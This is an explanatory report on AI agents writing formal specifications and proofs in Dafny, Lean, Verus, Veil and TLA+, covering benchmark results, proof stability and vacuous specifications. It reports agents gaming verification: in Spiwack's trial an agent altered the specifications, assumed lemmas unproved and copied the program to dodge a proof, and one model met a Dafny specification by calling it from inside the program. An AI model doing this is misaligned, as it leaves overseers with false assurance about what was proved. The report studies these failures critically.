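When the solver succeeds, it is very fast. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* (Sergey, 2026) describes using small proofs to test whether a specification gives the right answer on examples. Sergey, who builds verifiers on Lean, reports that Dafny's solver typically proves these in milliseconds, while in Lean many of them need a hand-written proof or an AI search. A budget that covers dozens of these proofs in Dafny covers only three or four in Lean.

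### Whether the proofs last

In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura complains that proofs break after solver updates and harmless rewordings of a specification. *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (2026) cites large projects at Microsoft and Amazon that ran into this problem. *Sundance* (2026), which presents a simple solver for program verification, cites a change that Dafny's maintainers proposed in 2021 to stop unrelated edits from affecting a proof.

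One cause is irrelevant context. A large project gives the solver many general facts that a particular proof doesn't need, and a small edit can lead it to try the wrong ones. A method called Shake removes some of these facts before the solver starts. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) suggests that Verus users could do something similar in the source code by bringing in general facts only where a proof needs them.

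Instability is also hard to measure. With a 60-second limit, a proof that takes 1 second on one run and 59 on the next has a perfect success rate, but one more edit might push it over the limit. *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* describes a finer measure of instability based on the spread of running times, with a failed run counted as twice the time limit.

Verifier updates can break AI tools as well as proofs. *ExVerus* reports that an older AI system, AutoVerus, performed worse with a 2025 version of Verus than with the 2024 version. The newer Verus rejected some proofs that the older one had accepted, and AutoVerus's prompts relied on the old error messages.

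*Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (2026), by Quentin Ochem, chief product officer of AdaCore, which develops SPARK tools, describes how an AI agent repaired a seven-year-old proof. Ochem had written and proved a SPARK program for moving data safely between areas of memory. The code was still correct, but the latest prover no longer accepted the proof. The agent received the code, the tools and the original blog post about the proof. With a few high-level hints, it repaired the proof in about an hour, a job that Ochem had expected to take several days. Ochem then asked it to make the proof easier for the solver, and the agent cut the time limit for each check from 600 seconds to 120 and lowered the prover's effort setting from level 4 to level 2.

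AdaCore has an obvious interest in this story, which is only one case. The agent also had an unusually good starting point, because a person had written the code and its assertions already showed why it was correct. Still, the story, like Tan's Dafny results, is evidence against de Moura's claim that such tools teach an AI nothing, because the prover identified each failed check and the agent could test every repair at once. The agent spent most of the hour running the prover, which Ochem considers much cheaper than running a language model.

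Ochem's experience supports de Moura on stability, since the proof broke although nobody had changed the code. AI makes such a break easier to repair, but the next update may cause another. This is probably tolerable for a company that keeps an agent and working tools, but it is a bigger problem for anyone who needs to recheck an old proof years later without repairing it first.

### Veil

Veil, the protocol verifier that Sergey's group built on Lean, combines the convenience of a solver with manual proof for when the solver fails. The user describes the system's state, its possible steps and the properties it should have. From this model, Veil can search small cases with a model checker, use an SMT solver to look for a proof, or give the user a Lean theorem to prove with tactics. According to Lean's page on Veil, Veil's developers have also proved in Lean that the model checker and the solver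 work on the same system.

Sergey's tutorial *Verifying Distributed Protocols in Veil* (2026) applies Veil to Floodset, a protocol that lets machines agree on a value even if up to *t* of them crash. In each of *t* + 1 rounds, every working machine sends all the values it knows to all the others. At the end, each machine chooses the smallest value it knows. A machine can crash partway through sending, so that only some of the others receive its values. But *t* crashes cannot disrupt all *t* + 1 rounds, and after one undisrupted round every working machine knows the same values.

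Sergey checked the protocol as follows:

1. Veil's model checker, Lace, searched the case of three machines, two values and at most one crash. It found 362 distinct states and no disagreement. When Sergey deliberately removed the rule about choosing the smallest value, Lace produced a run in which two machines chose differently.
2. Sergey asked Veil to prove that the machines always agree, and that they choose a value some machine started with. Veil generated 12 theorems. The solver proved ten and refuted two.
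3. The first counterexample contained a machine that had chosen a value it had never seen. No real run reaches such a state, so Sergey added an invariant to exclude it. Veil then produced another impossible state.
4. Claude Code, given the counterexamples, found most of the invariants the proof needed within a couple of minutes. With the full set, the solver proved every theorem, for any number of machines, values and crashes.

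The original paper, *Veil* (2025), tested the tool on 16 protocols whose invariants were already available. Veil verified all of them, 14 in under 15 seconds each, while Ivy, an older solver-based tool for protocols, timed out on two. Pîrlea and colleagues nevertheless report that Veil's automated proofs are usually more than ten times slower than Ivy's. The gap is smaller on hard problems, where the solver takes most of the time. Their largest example took 160 seconds in Veil and 50 in Ivy.

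In the version that the 2025 paper describes, Veil accepts the solver's answer by default. Users can instead have Lean rebuild and check the solver's proof, which takes three to five times as long. Only this second setting produces the full formal proof that de Moura describes, and users need it to get the small trusted base that Lean's advocates promise.

### What Veil exposed in Rabia

Rabia is a protocol in which machines make random choices to help them reach agreement. To verify it, its designers checked some of its invariants automatically with Ivy, then copied these into Rocq as assumptions to prove further invariants that they couldn't prove in Ivy's simpler logic. Some of those proofs needed induction over the protocol's phases.

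Pîrlea's team translated the Ivy version into Veil and then tried to rebuild the Rocq proofs on top of it. Lean rejected one step because an invariant in the Ivy version did not match the one the Rocq version assumed. Part of the Rocq proof therefore depended on a statement that Ivy had not checked. Neither tool could detect the mismatch, because each checked only its own half of the proof. The team then verified all the additional invariants in Veil. De Moura adds that the result covers agreement and validity for any number of machines.

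The error was in the link between two proofs. *Veil* reports no fault in Rabia itself and no use of AI in this work. But the same kind of error could easily occur when AI agents verify different parts of a system in different tools and someone copies the results across by hand.

Veil checks a model of a protocol, not the code that implements it. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2026), a survey of how researchers verify consensus protocols, notes that Veil had no built-in support for liveness properties as of March 2026. An April talk, *Multi-Modal Verification of Transition Systems* (Pîrlea, 2026), still listed liveness as future work, although Lean's package page for Veil 2.0 includes liveness in its description of the tool.

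### Does searching first save effort?

Veil's supporters recommend searching a model for errors before trying to prove it correct, to avoid wasting work on a broken design. They claim that the counterexamples this search finds also make the proof easier, because they help to find the inductive invariant.

The best evidence for this claim comes from Cao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models*. Their tool, IC3Syn, builds an invariant for a TLA+ model piece by piece:

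1. The model checker Apalache looks for a state that the current invariant allows but that is one step away from breaking the safety property.
2. Apalache works backwards from that state. If it gets all the way to a starting state, the protocol has a real bug.
3. Otherwise, a language model proposes conditions that would rule the state out.
4. TLC discards any condition that fails in a reachable state of a small version of the protocol. Apalache checks the rest before IC3Syn adds them, and the process repeats until the invariant is inductive.

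One of the test protocols has several machines decide together whether to commit a transaction or abort it. When Cao and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for the whole invariant at once, it made 44 attempts and ran out of time. Its attempts contained many correct conditions, but also some that were too strong. They often included the condition that the machines abort only if one of them fails to vote yes, but the machines can also abort after one votes yes and then crashes. The counterexamples did not show which condition was wrong. With the same model, IC3Syn needed two model calls and finished in 171 seconds.

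| Method | Protocols solved, out of 29 |
|---|---|
| IC3Syn with Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 |
| IC3Syn with Gemini 3 Flash, a weaker model | 27 |
| IC3PO, an earlier tool that uses no language model | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, asked for the whole invariant | 23 |

AI agents then wrote most of the proofs that these 29 invariants of human-designed protocols hold for systems of any size, and TLA+'s proof system accepted them.

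The savings came on the hard problems. Claude solved 23 protocols without IC3Syn's step-by-step search, and was faster than IC3Syn on 19 of them. A model checker still tested each of Claude's attempts and returned a counterexample when one failed, so the experiment doesn't show how Claude would do with no search at all. A team could reasonably ask for the whole invariant first and start the slower step-by-step search only if that fails.

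Once a good invariant is available, proving it may no longer be the slow part. The blog post *Towards Autonomous Protocol Proofs* (2026) describes giving Claude Opus 4.6 a ready-made, 12-part invariant for Raft, the log-copying protocol. TLA+'s proof system could not verify the invariant automatically. Claude wrote the proofs that each step of the protocol preserves it, spending at most 30 to 40 minutes on each part. The blogger estimates that this would once have taken a strong graduate student months. Raft is very well documented, which probably helped. The blogger still prefers to search finite cases for everyday engineering, because a search is easier to repeat whenever the design changes.

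Nobody seems to have compared a team that searches first with one that goes straight to proof. Sergey's work on Floodset suggests one way that going straight to proof could waste time. Claude Code wrote valid Veil syntax, but its models of the protocol left out essential behaviour. An early version did not allow a crashing machine to send its message to only some of the others, so all the machines agreed after a single round. A proof of agreement would have succeeded for this model but would not have applied to the real protocol. Sergey found such mistakes by running Lace to see which situations the model could reach.

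## How well AI systems work with each tool

Given a precise specification for a short program, a good AI agent can now usually write the program and a checked proof for less than a dollar. Deciding what to prove, modelling a large system and supervising the agent are still expensive.

### The vericoding benchmark of September 2025

The success rates that Tegmark presented in 2025 come from a study by his MIT group and the Beneficial AI Foundation. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, assembled 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean and tested nine AI models. One task supplies a specification for adding two binary numbers, stored as lists of digits. The model has to write the function and prove that its result is always the sum. Each test ran as follows:

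1. The model received the specification with gaps where the code and proof belonged.
2. It filled the gaps, and a script rejected known tricks, such as Lean's `sorry`.
3. The checker ran on the result. If the check failed, the model saw the error messages and tried again, for up to five attempts in all (ten on a set of hard arithmetic tasks).

AI therefore wrote both the code and the proof in every success. The main results leave out specifications that failed quality checks and a large set of weaker Lean ones:

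| | Tasks | Solved by at least one model | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 82% | Claude Opus 4.1, 67.5% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 44% | GPT-5, 30.9% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 27% | GPT-5, 17.9% |

The tasks differed between languages, so these rates don't rank the languages fairly. A quarter of the Lean tasks relied on a new Lean feature for reasoning about Hoare triples, and the nine models together solved only 7.6% of those tasks. Without them, the Lean rate would be about 33%. Verus proofs also had to rule out integer overflow. AI had translated many of the specifications between languages. In a sample of successful solutions, roughly 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had poor translations.

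The method also suited Dafny better. The models got feedback only after submitting a whole solution, which is less of a handicap in Dafny because a solver fills in most of the small steps.

Still, these models were probably better at Dafny than at Verus, and worst at Lean. Of the tasks derived from VERINA, an earlier benchmark, 87% were solved by at least one model in Dafny, 47% in Verus and 25% in Lean. Bursuc and colleagues think the models did poorly in Lean mostly because they had learned it from mathematics rather than from verified programs.

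Dafny scores have risen quickly. DafnyBench supplies both the code and the specification, and the model adds only the annotations that the proof needs. The best score rose from 68% with Claude 3 Opus in June 2024 to 89% with Claude Opus 4.1 in September 2025.

### Lean results in 2026

*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), another MIT thesis that Tegmark supervised, retested 423 of the Lean tasks in May 2026. It left out the others mainly because their specifications came from less reliable sources, such as AI translations of English documentation.

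Newer models had barely improved when tested with the original method and no room to reason before answering. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of the tasks, compared with 22.5% of the same tasks for GPT-5 in 2025. Yao then turned the models into agents that could reason before answering, see all their earlier attempts and errors, and search Mathlib for useful theorems.

| Model | Original method | Agent, 10 model calls | Agent, 50 model calls |
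|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.6% | 60.3% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 36.6% | 57.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.2% | 22.5% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.0% | 14.2% | 24.6% |

Extra attempts at the checker don't explain the jump at ten calls. GPT-5.4 averaged about 3.5 submissions in those calls, fewer than the five the original method allowed, and spent most of its effort searching the library. Memorised answers are also unlikely to explain the jump, since they would presumably have helped GPT-5.4 with the original method too. Yao made the three changes together, so it's unclear which one helped most. The weaker models also improved but remained far behind.

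Using GPT-5.4 to write proofs for all 423 tasks, with up to ten calls per task, cost $65, or about 15 cents a task. Yao calculated this from list prices and assumed that the model could reread earlier text for free. Raising the limit to fifty calls used about twice as many tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for), so it probably cost around 30 cents a task.

GPT-5.4 needed many calls to solve the hardest tasks, 62 problems about arithmetic on very large numbers. It had solved 20 of them after 20 calls, 42 after 30 and 54 after 50. Yao suspects that the model kept using its first strategy for a while before it tried a better one. Yao therefore added a supervising agent that sent other agents to try different strategies. This solved the hardest problems sooner for the same number of tokens, but over 50 calls it solved only 88.2% of all the tasks, because switching between agents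 interrupted long lines of work.

These results show that Lean's 27% reflected the models and the method more than Lean itself. Yao did not run the agent in Dafny or Verus, so the results don't show whether Lean has overtaken those tools.

Scores on CLEVER, a set of 161 Lean problems, rose even faster. Early models fully solved only one. In May 2026, *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* reported that Claude Code completed the whole process from specification to proof on 98.1% of the problems whose own specifications were consistent. When it had to prove that code met CLEVER's correct reference specifications, it succeeded on 87.5%.

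### When the AI also chooses the theorems

Scores from different benchmarks are easy to misread because some benchmarks leave much more of the work to the AI. *P³* (2026), a paper on planning programs and proofs together, compares what they require. In DafnyBench, the model writes only the proof. In the vericoding benchmark and *AlgoVeri*, it writes the code and the proof. In VERINA and CLEVER, it also writes the specification.

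Miranda, Daruru and colleagues (2026), in *VeriBench*, leave even more to the AI. Their benchmark has 884 tasks, and their main results cover a core set. An agent receives a Python program and has an hour to write a Lean version of it with tests, theorems and proofs. The score combines three numbers between 0 and 1:

- *a*, the share of files that Lean accepts as well formed
- *b*, the average share of an agent's theorems that it proves without `sorry`
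- *c*, an AI judge's estimate of how well the theorems match a reference set that people reviewed

The score is the cube root of *abc*, so a very low result on any one of them pulls down the total.

| System | Files accepted | Theorems proved | Match with reference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 0.237 | 0.102 | 0.29 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.114 | 0.098 | 0.22 |
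| Sonnet 4.6, one call, no tools | 0.31 | 0.282 | 0.105 | 0.21 |

GPT-5.4 also solved 95% of Yao's tasks. It did much worse here partly because it wasn't told which theorems to prove. Another reason is that *VeriBench* lets agents leave `sorry` in their proofs, whereas Yao counted any gap as a failure. The agents may have got every file accepted partly by leaving proofs unfinished. A file that Lean rejects scores zero for theorems proved, so the single-call model must have proved about nine-tenths of the theorems in the files that Lean accepted, perhaps because it stated easier ones.

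The low match scores are harder to interpret, partly because an agent gets little credit for a true and useful theorem that differs from the reference. The judge was itself an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Miranda and colleagues compared a different AI judge with human ratings, the correlation was only a moderate 0.61. The reference files are also incomplete, with finished proofs for only 57% of their theorems. The results support the view that AI has serious difficulty choosing theorems, but they don't measure that difficulty very precisely.

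### Writing TLA+ models

An AI that writes a TLA+ model usually doesn't have to prove anything, but the model has to match the system. *SysMoBench* (2025) tests this on 11 real systems at four levels:

1. The model compiles.
2. TLC can run it without errors.
3. It allows the steps in recorded runs of the real system.
4. It satisfies safety and liveness properties that people supplied.

The first results covered Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. All four did well on a spinlock, a simple lock that a waiting thread keeps checking until it is free, but much worse on etcd's version of Raft. Even when the prompt included the code and a long list of what to model and what to leave out, only Claude Sonnet 4 produced a model that compiled, and under 8% of the actions it was supposed to model matched the recorded runs.

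Across the benchmark, the AI-written models violated about 8% of the safety properties and 42% of the liveness properties. Liveness violations were likely more common because a TLA+ model normally has to state which steps must eventually happen. If the AI omits one of these rules, the model can stop, which violates a liveness property but not a safety property.

Some mistakes were very basic. A blog review also titled *SysMoBench* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-R1 wrote mathematical symbols instead of TLA+'s plain-text operators, and that GPT-5 and Gemini mixed in Python. The reviewer also asks whether the third level penalises good modelling, since a good model leaves out irrelevant detail and so may match the code less closely.

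The benchmark's team later tested 11 newer models. According to its 2026 article for SIGOPS, nearly all of them wrote valid TLA+, but they averaged about 46% on matching recorded runs and 41% on the properties. These averages include easy systems such as the spinlock, so they aren't comparable with the 8% for etcd.

The article gives an example from ZooKeeper, a service that helps machines coordinate. When a server changes its vote for a leader, ZooKeeper replaces the old vote with the new one. The model that Claude Sonnet wrote kept both votes, so it could reach states that the real system never enters. The model also ignored messages from a later election round, whereas a real server joins that round and then processes the message. Both versions look reasonable, and an engineer would have to know the code well to spot the errors.

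Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, asked AI models to write TLA+ specifications from English descriptions, without any code. They collected 205 existing specifications and tested 30 AI models on 26 of them. The abstract's figure of at most 8.6% semantically correct results is an average for 25 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download), many of them tiny, with the best of four prompts. The best of these models, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, succeeded on 14 of the 26, or 53.8%.

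The open-weight models scored zero with the other three prompts, but nearly all of those failures came from set-up faults such as missing files. GPT-5 was tested with only one of these prompts and succeeded on 7 of the 26 (26.9%). "Semantically correct" meant only that TLC ran and found no error, so a specification could pass while describing the wrong system.

In this study, the AI had to write the whole specification in one go, so a single stray semicolon could ruin an otherwise good answer. An agent with tools can find and fix such mistakes. The parser locates the semicolon, TLC produces a counterexample if a property fails, and a comparison with recorded runs shows which action doesn't match the code. Specula, whose agents work this way, got full marks on SysMoBench for matching recorded runs and satisfying the properties. The same team built Specula and the benchmark, but the team reports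 that Claude Code and Codex are also good at this work. The Alloy results, which also come mostly from older AI models, probably understate what such an agent could do today.

### Why success in mathematics carries over only partly

AI systems are now very good at formal proofs in mathematics. Bursuc and colleagues report that Seed-Prover, helped by a geometry program, solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. In October 2026, four systems had perfect scores on Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a test of formally verified mathematics. One of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5, averaged 56 cents and just under six minutes per problem.

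These results are strong evidence that AI can write difficult formal proofs. But a known theorem is in some ways a convenient target. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, fits on one line: for any whole number *n* greater than 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup>. Nobody disputes what this means, and mathematicians already have a proof on paper.

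A software team often has neither advantage, because somebody has to write the specification, and the program may be wrong, in which case no proof exists. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) add in *VeriSoftBench* that most tests of AI provers come from mathematics in and around Mathlib, whereas proofs about software depend on many definitions within each codebase. An agent that verifies a payment system, for example, has to learn what that system counts as a settled payment, which Mathlib doesn't define. Software also keeps changing, and a change to the code can break finished proofs.

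### Trials on real programs

In *Lean Squad* (2026), GitHub researcher Don Syme describes an automated workflow in which agents study existing code, decide what to specify and prove theorems about it in Lean. With close to no human labour, the agents produced more than 1,200 theorems for three real codebases and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. The bugs are more impressive than the number of theorems, because agents that choose their own theorems can choose easy ones. The experiment tested AI as a verifier of existing software, so it provides little evidence of how well AI can write new software that is easy to verify.

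Another programmer used AI to verify a fix for the bug behind the 2023 failure of Britain's air traffic control system. The software had to match two descriptions of the same flight, one of which listed extra waypoints. In *Using algebra and LLMs to verify a flight-plan bug fix in Lean*, the programmer calls AI excellent at routine proofs but not great at specifications. The proof became manageable only after the programmer restated the problem algebraically.

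Spiwack's trial at Tweag, the SAT solver in Rocq, gives the fullest account of what supervision involves. Spiwack wrote the specifications and left nearly everything else to the AI agent. The solver's specification was simple, but the main invariant behind it took about 50 lines, and he got it wrong at first, so the agent spent a long time trying to prove something false. When the agent decided a statement was unprovable, though, it could usually produce a counterexample and explain it well. It was also good at repairing proofs after he changed the code.

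Spiwack had to watch the agent closely. At times it changed his specifications, assumed lemmas instead of proving them, and made the program slower to simplify a proof. Once it copied the entire program to avoid proving that a revised version was correct. A cheaper AI model gave disastrous results. By the end, the proof file was more than 7,000 lines long, and Spiwack no longer understood it well enough to tell whether the agent was stuck or just slow.

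Overall, this was much faster than writing the program and its proofs by hand, but slower than writing the program by hand with no proofs. This is one small project by an expert, and a team with better specifications or cheaper models might do better. But a company deciding whether to verify its software will probably compare the work with writing the program without proofs, as Spiwack did, since that is usually its alternative. Spiwack advises keeping the most important theorem statements separate from the proofs, so that a reviewer can see at once if the agent has changed them.

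## Whether the specification says what was meant

All these tools check code against a specification, so a pass means little if the specification is wrong. Sceptics think AI makes this old weakness much worse. When an AI writes the code, the specification and the proof, it can carry one misunderstanding through all three, and the checker will still accept them. A person could write the specification instead, but people often can't state exactly what they want. *The Specification Spectrum* adds that programmers work out a mental specification as they write code by hand, which someone who gets the code from an AI hasn't done.

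*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, an essay by experienced users of provers, warns that people very commonly make a proof trivial by accident because they define a concept wrongly. For example, a proof that a translation from Python to Lean preserves what each program does might assume that every program finishes. The essay adds that a specification that also covers the compiler and the chip may be as hard to review as the code.

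### Assertions that cannot fail

Hillel Wayne, a consultant and TLA+ expert, gave a good example in March 2026. *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* examines a GitHub project with AI-written models in Alloy and TLA+. The Alloy model describes when a computer may import a snapshot of data. Let P mean that the policy allows unsigned imports, and Q that the snapshot is signed. The model defines

> canImport = P ∨ Q

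where ∨ means "or". It then makes two assertions, using ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and → for "implies":

> (¬P ∧ ¬Q) → ¬canImport
>
> Q → canImport

Substituting the definition turns the first assertion into (¬P ∧ ¬Q) → ¬(P ∨ Q). But "not (P or Q)" means the same as "not P and not Q", so the assertion has the form A → A. The second becomes Q → (P ∨ Q), which is also true whatever P and Q are:

| P | Q | canImport | First assertion | Second assertion |
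|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True | True |
| True | False | True | True | True |
| False | True | True | True | True |
| False | False | False | True | True |

No scope, however large, contains a counterexample. At most, the assertions guard against a later mistake in the definition, and they don't do that very well. If somebody changed "or" to "and", the second assertion would fail but the first would still pass.

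It would have been more useful for the AI to assert that, under the strict policy, every snapshot the computer may import has at least one signature. Alloy would then have found a snapshot marked as signed that had no signatures, because the model records whether a snapshot is signed separately from its set of signatures, and nothing connects the two. Nobody can have run the model, because it lacks a line it needs to compile.

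The project's TLA+ model has a similar problem. One step marks a malicious payload as detected and sets the decision to "block". The property to check is that the decision is "block" whenever a malicious payload is marked as detected. This could fail only if some other step changed one variable without updating the other.

Wayne calls such properties "obvious" and finds them in almost every AI-written specification. They help confirm that a model behaves as expected, but the real value of formal methods comes from "subtle" properties, which fail because of concurrency, unpredictable choices or mistakes several steps apart. `NoOversell` is subtle because the original ticket shop breaks it only when two clients' steps interleave. Wayne and a client asked Claude for a good liveness property, and it couldn't produce one. AI-written models also did badly on liveness in SysMoBench.

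Experts get more out of the same AI models. Wayne cites a specification that Cheng Huang, an experienced specifier, produced with AI. It includes a much stronger property, that no read may return an older version of the data than an earlier commit. That system already had a complete specification in P, which may have helped. Wayne can also usually get more interesting properties from an AI than clients can. This reliance on expertise is a problem for anyone who hopes that AI will bring formal methods to ordinary developers. Wayne doesn't know whether AI would cut the practice they need from 80 hours to 20 or only to 75.

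Wayne warned that the article might be obsolete by June, and it is now slightly out of date. By July, Specula's agents were writing invariants that exposed real concurrency bugs, but they followed a procedure that experts had designed. A beginner who simply asks for a specification may still get one that states only obvious properties.

### A ticket shop that sells nothing

A *vacuous specification* holds whatever the program does. The ticket shop's requirement, `sold ≤ capacity`, isn't vacuous, because the original shop violates it, but a shop that never sells a ticket meets it. That shop is easier to verify than the real one, since `sold` stays at 0 and the proof needs no stronger invariant. An AI looking for the easiest way to a finished proof could well write a shop like that.

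The owner can add requirements, but each addition may leave another way out:

| Requirement added | A useless shop that meets every requirement so far |
|---|---|
| `sold ≤ capacity` at every moment | One that never answers anybody |
| Every client who asks eventually gets a ticket or a refusal | One that refuses everybody |
| A client gets a refusal only when `sold = capacity` | One that gives everybody a ticket and never adds to `sold` |
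| `sold` equals the number of tickets issued | None of these three |

The four requirements together are reasonable, but the owner had to think of every one, and they still don't mention prices or refunds.

### Finding the rule and finding the violation

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) defines a *logic bug* as a case where software breaks one of the implicit rules that govern how it should work. The study measured how much knowing the rule in advance helps an AI find the bug. The researchers took 21 known bugs from four libraries, including the database SQLite, and gave Claude Mythos 5 the unrepaired code. In half the trials, they also supplied the rule, or invariant, that the code violated. In each of three runs per bug, the model could submit up to 1,000 inputs. It succeeded if any of them made the unrepaired program behave differently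 from the repaired one.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* gives the results for the two best methods:

| Method | Bugs found without the invariant | Bugs found with it |
|---|---|---|
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |

The two other methods relied on specialised tools and did far worse. AI-assisted fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs, found no bugs without the invariant and one with it. Symbolic execution, in which a tool works out which inputs lead down each path through the code, also found none without the invariant. With it, the model found 13 bugs, but by reading the code, and the tool confirmed only two of them.

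Once the model knew the rule, it could nearly always find the violation. The hard part was working out the rule, and the researchers likewise name "forming the hypothesis given only the source code" as a continuing challenge. This supports the sceptics, because somebody has to write the rule into the specification.

The gap probably overstates the difficulty, though. The researchers always supplied the one rule that the code broke, which also told the model where to look. The runs also found 316 other bugs in the same old versions, so a model that missed the target bug may have inferred other rules correctly. Newer models are also better at working without the rule. In code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memory may have helped the newest models, which could recall most of the bugs disclosed up to 2024. Of the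 nine bugs that no model recalled, Mythos 5.2 found five.

An informal proof is an argument in ordinary language, and no kernel checks it. The study gave credit for triggering a bug and didn't test whether the arguments were sound. Without the invariant, the informal proofs missed 13 known bugs, so an informal proof that finds no bugs doesn't guarantee that there are none. A formal proof would rule out gaps in the argument, but someone would still have to supply the right invariant.

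Older evidence also suggests that AI often misjudges what code is supposed to do. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent infer properties of Python libraries from their code and documentation, then test whether those properties held. Only 56% of its bug reports were valid.

### Whether reviewers would notice

The obvious safeguard is to have someone who understands the business approve the specification. This works best when the central requirement is short. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a one-sentence blockchain requirement that any transaction the network accepts must be able to pay at least its fees when it runs. If a transaction can't pay, the chain may halt. Any blockchain engineer can judge whether that requirement is right, but someone who reads Rocq still has to confirm that the formal version means the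 same.

People seem to be worse at that second task than they think. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to judge specifications for a simple game of capture the flag. Participants had to say whether every plan that satisfied a specification would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it. They were right only 45% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. They usually recognised specifications that guaranteed a win, but wrongly approved most of those that allowed a loss. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident. Rewriting the formulas as indented English or as decision trees made no significant difference.

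Most participants had no background in formal methods and learned the notation during the experiment, so engineers reviewing their own system might do much better. The bias towards approval is still worrying, because a busy reviewer hopes to approve the specification. Siu and colleagues describe an earlier study in which trained computer scientists fell back on everyday reasoning when a formal specification mentioned familiar things. Wayne's TLA+ example has a property called `NoExploitAllowed`, and a reviewer could easily trust that name without reading the formula.

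Most of the systems and safety engineers surveyed at Bosch also found formal notation hard to some degree, according to *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023). Very short specifications may be an exception. In *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026), two PhD students with seven years of Java experience separately rated 100 specifications of small Java methods and agreed almost perfectly on which were complete.

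Reviewers who can't read a formula can still judge concrete situations, like the test cases in Cunha and Macedo's Alloy experiment.

### A second AI as a check

A team could have two AI models interpret the requirements independently and compare the results. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, tried this on the entry criteria of 96 clinical trials. One model turned the text into a Dafny specification. The other used the same text to write a program that decides who is eligible, without seeing the first model's thresholds. Dafny then checked whether the program met the specification.

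When GPT-4.1-mini played both roles, the two versions agreed in 59.3% of the cases that could be compared. With two newer models, GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.4-mini, the versions agreed in only 34.4% and contradicted each other in 42.7%. Some of this disagreement came from the prompts, which told the first model to follow the wording literally and the second to infer what the doctors intended. Even so, a person should read each passage where the versions contradict each other.

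Agreement is harder to interpret. In an early version of the experiment, both models received the same list of facts already extracted from the text. Dafny accepted 50 of 52 programs on the first attempt, but any error in the list would have passed into both the specification and the program. In a later run, one model met the specification by calling it from inside the program. Two independent readings can also share a mistake, especially if both come from the same model.

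### A simple program as the specification

De Moura's answer to the sceptics is to use a slow but obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. For the ticket shop, this could be a function that serves one client at a time. In Lean:

```
def ask (sold capacity : Nat) : Nat × Bool :=
  if sold < capacity then (sold + 1, true) else (sold, false)
```

The function returns the new value of `sold` and whether the client gets a ticket. When the real shop serves many clients at once, its answers and final count must match what this function would give if it served those clients one at a time in some order. This requirement rules out overselling, needless refusals and uncounted tickets. The owner only has to add that every client eventually gets an answer. This specification is also much easier to read than four separate rules.

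This works less well when the simple program would be nearly as complicated as the real one, as in a tax system with thousands of special cases. Also, if an AI derives the simple program from the existing code, it may copy the bugs.

Existing tests can play a similar role. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude turned the fuzz tests of 123 open-source libraries into formal specifications, then proved that the compiled code meets them. Because the tests already existed, Claude had less freedom to choose specifications that were easy to prove. But the specifications mostly concern crashes, so a library that returned a wrong answer without crashing could still meet them. РБК-Україна's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* reports Anthropic's warning that each guarantee covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions in its proof.

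### Checks for vacuity

Hardware engineers faced vacuous specifications long before language models. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) quotes an IBM finding that typically 20% of formulas were trivially valid when engineers first ran formal verification. Every trivially valid formula pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumed environment.

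The standard check replaces part of a formula and tests whether the result changes. For the property that the system eventually acknowledges every request, the check can replace the acknowledgement with something impossible. The new property can hold only if no request ever arrives, so if the checker accepts it, the original property passed only because there were no requests to acknowledge.

AI tools now run similar checks. The pipeline in *P³* (2026) has a language model reject Lean specifications that a trivial tactic could prove, that are tautologies or duplicates, or that don't depend on the code. These rules would probably have caught Wayne's Alloy assertions, but they would not catch `sold ≤ capacity`, which depends on the code but is too weak.

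### Deliberately broken code

A stronger test is to break the program on purpose and confirm that verification fails. If the owner removes the lock from the ticket shop, `sold ≤ capacity` fails, as it should. If the owner makes the shop refuse everybody, the property still holds, which shows that it doesn't require the shop to serve clients.

Misu and colleagues ran such tests on 14,936 verifier-accepted specifications of Java methods, nearly all written by AI models. Of these, 22.7% placed no condition on the result. Only 35.6% both allowed most correct results and ruled out most wrong ones.

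One of the methods swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters unchanged. The AI-written specification required only that a lowercase letter become some uppercase letter, so a program that turned every lowercase letter into "Q" would have met it. The specification also excluded valid inputs such as "+".

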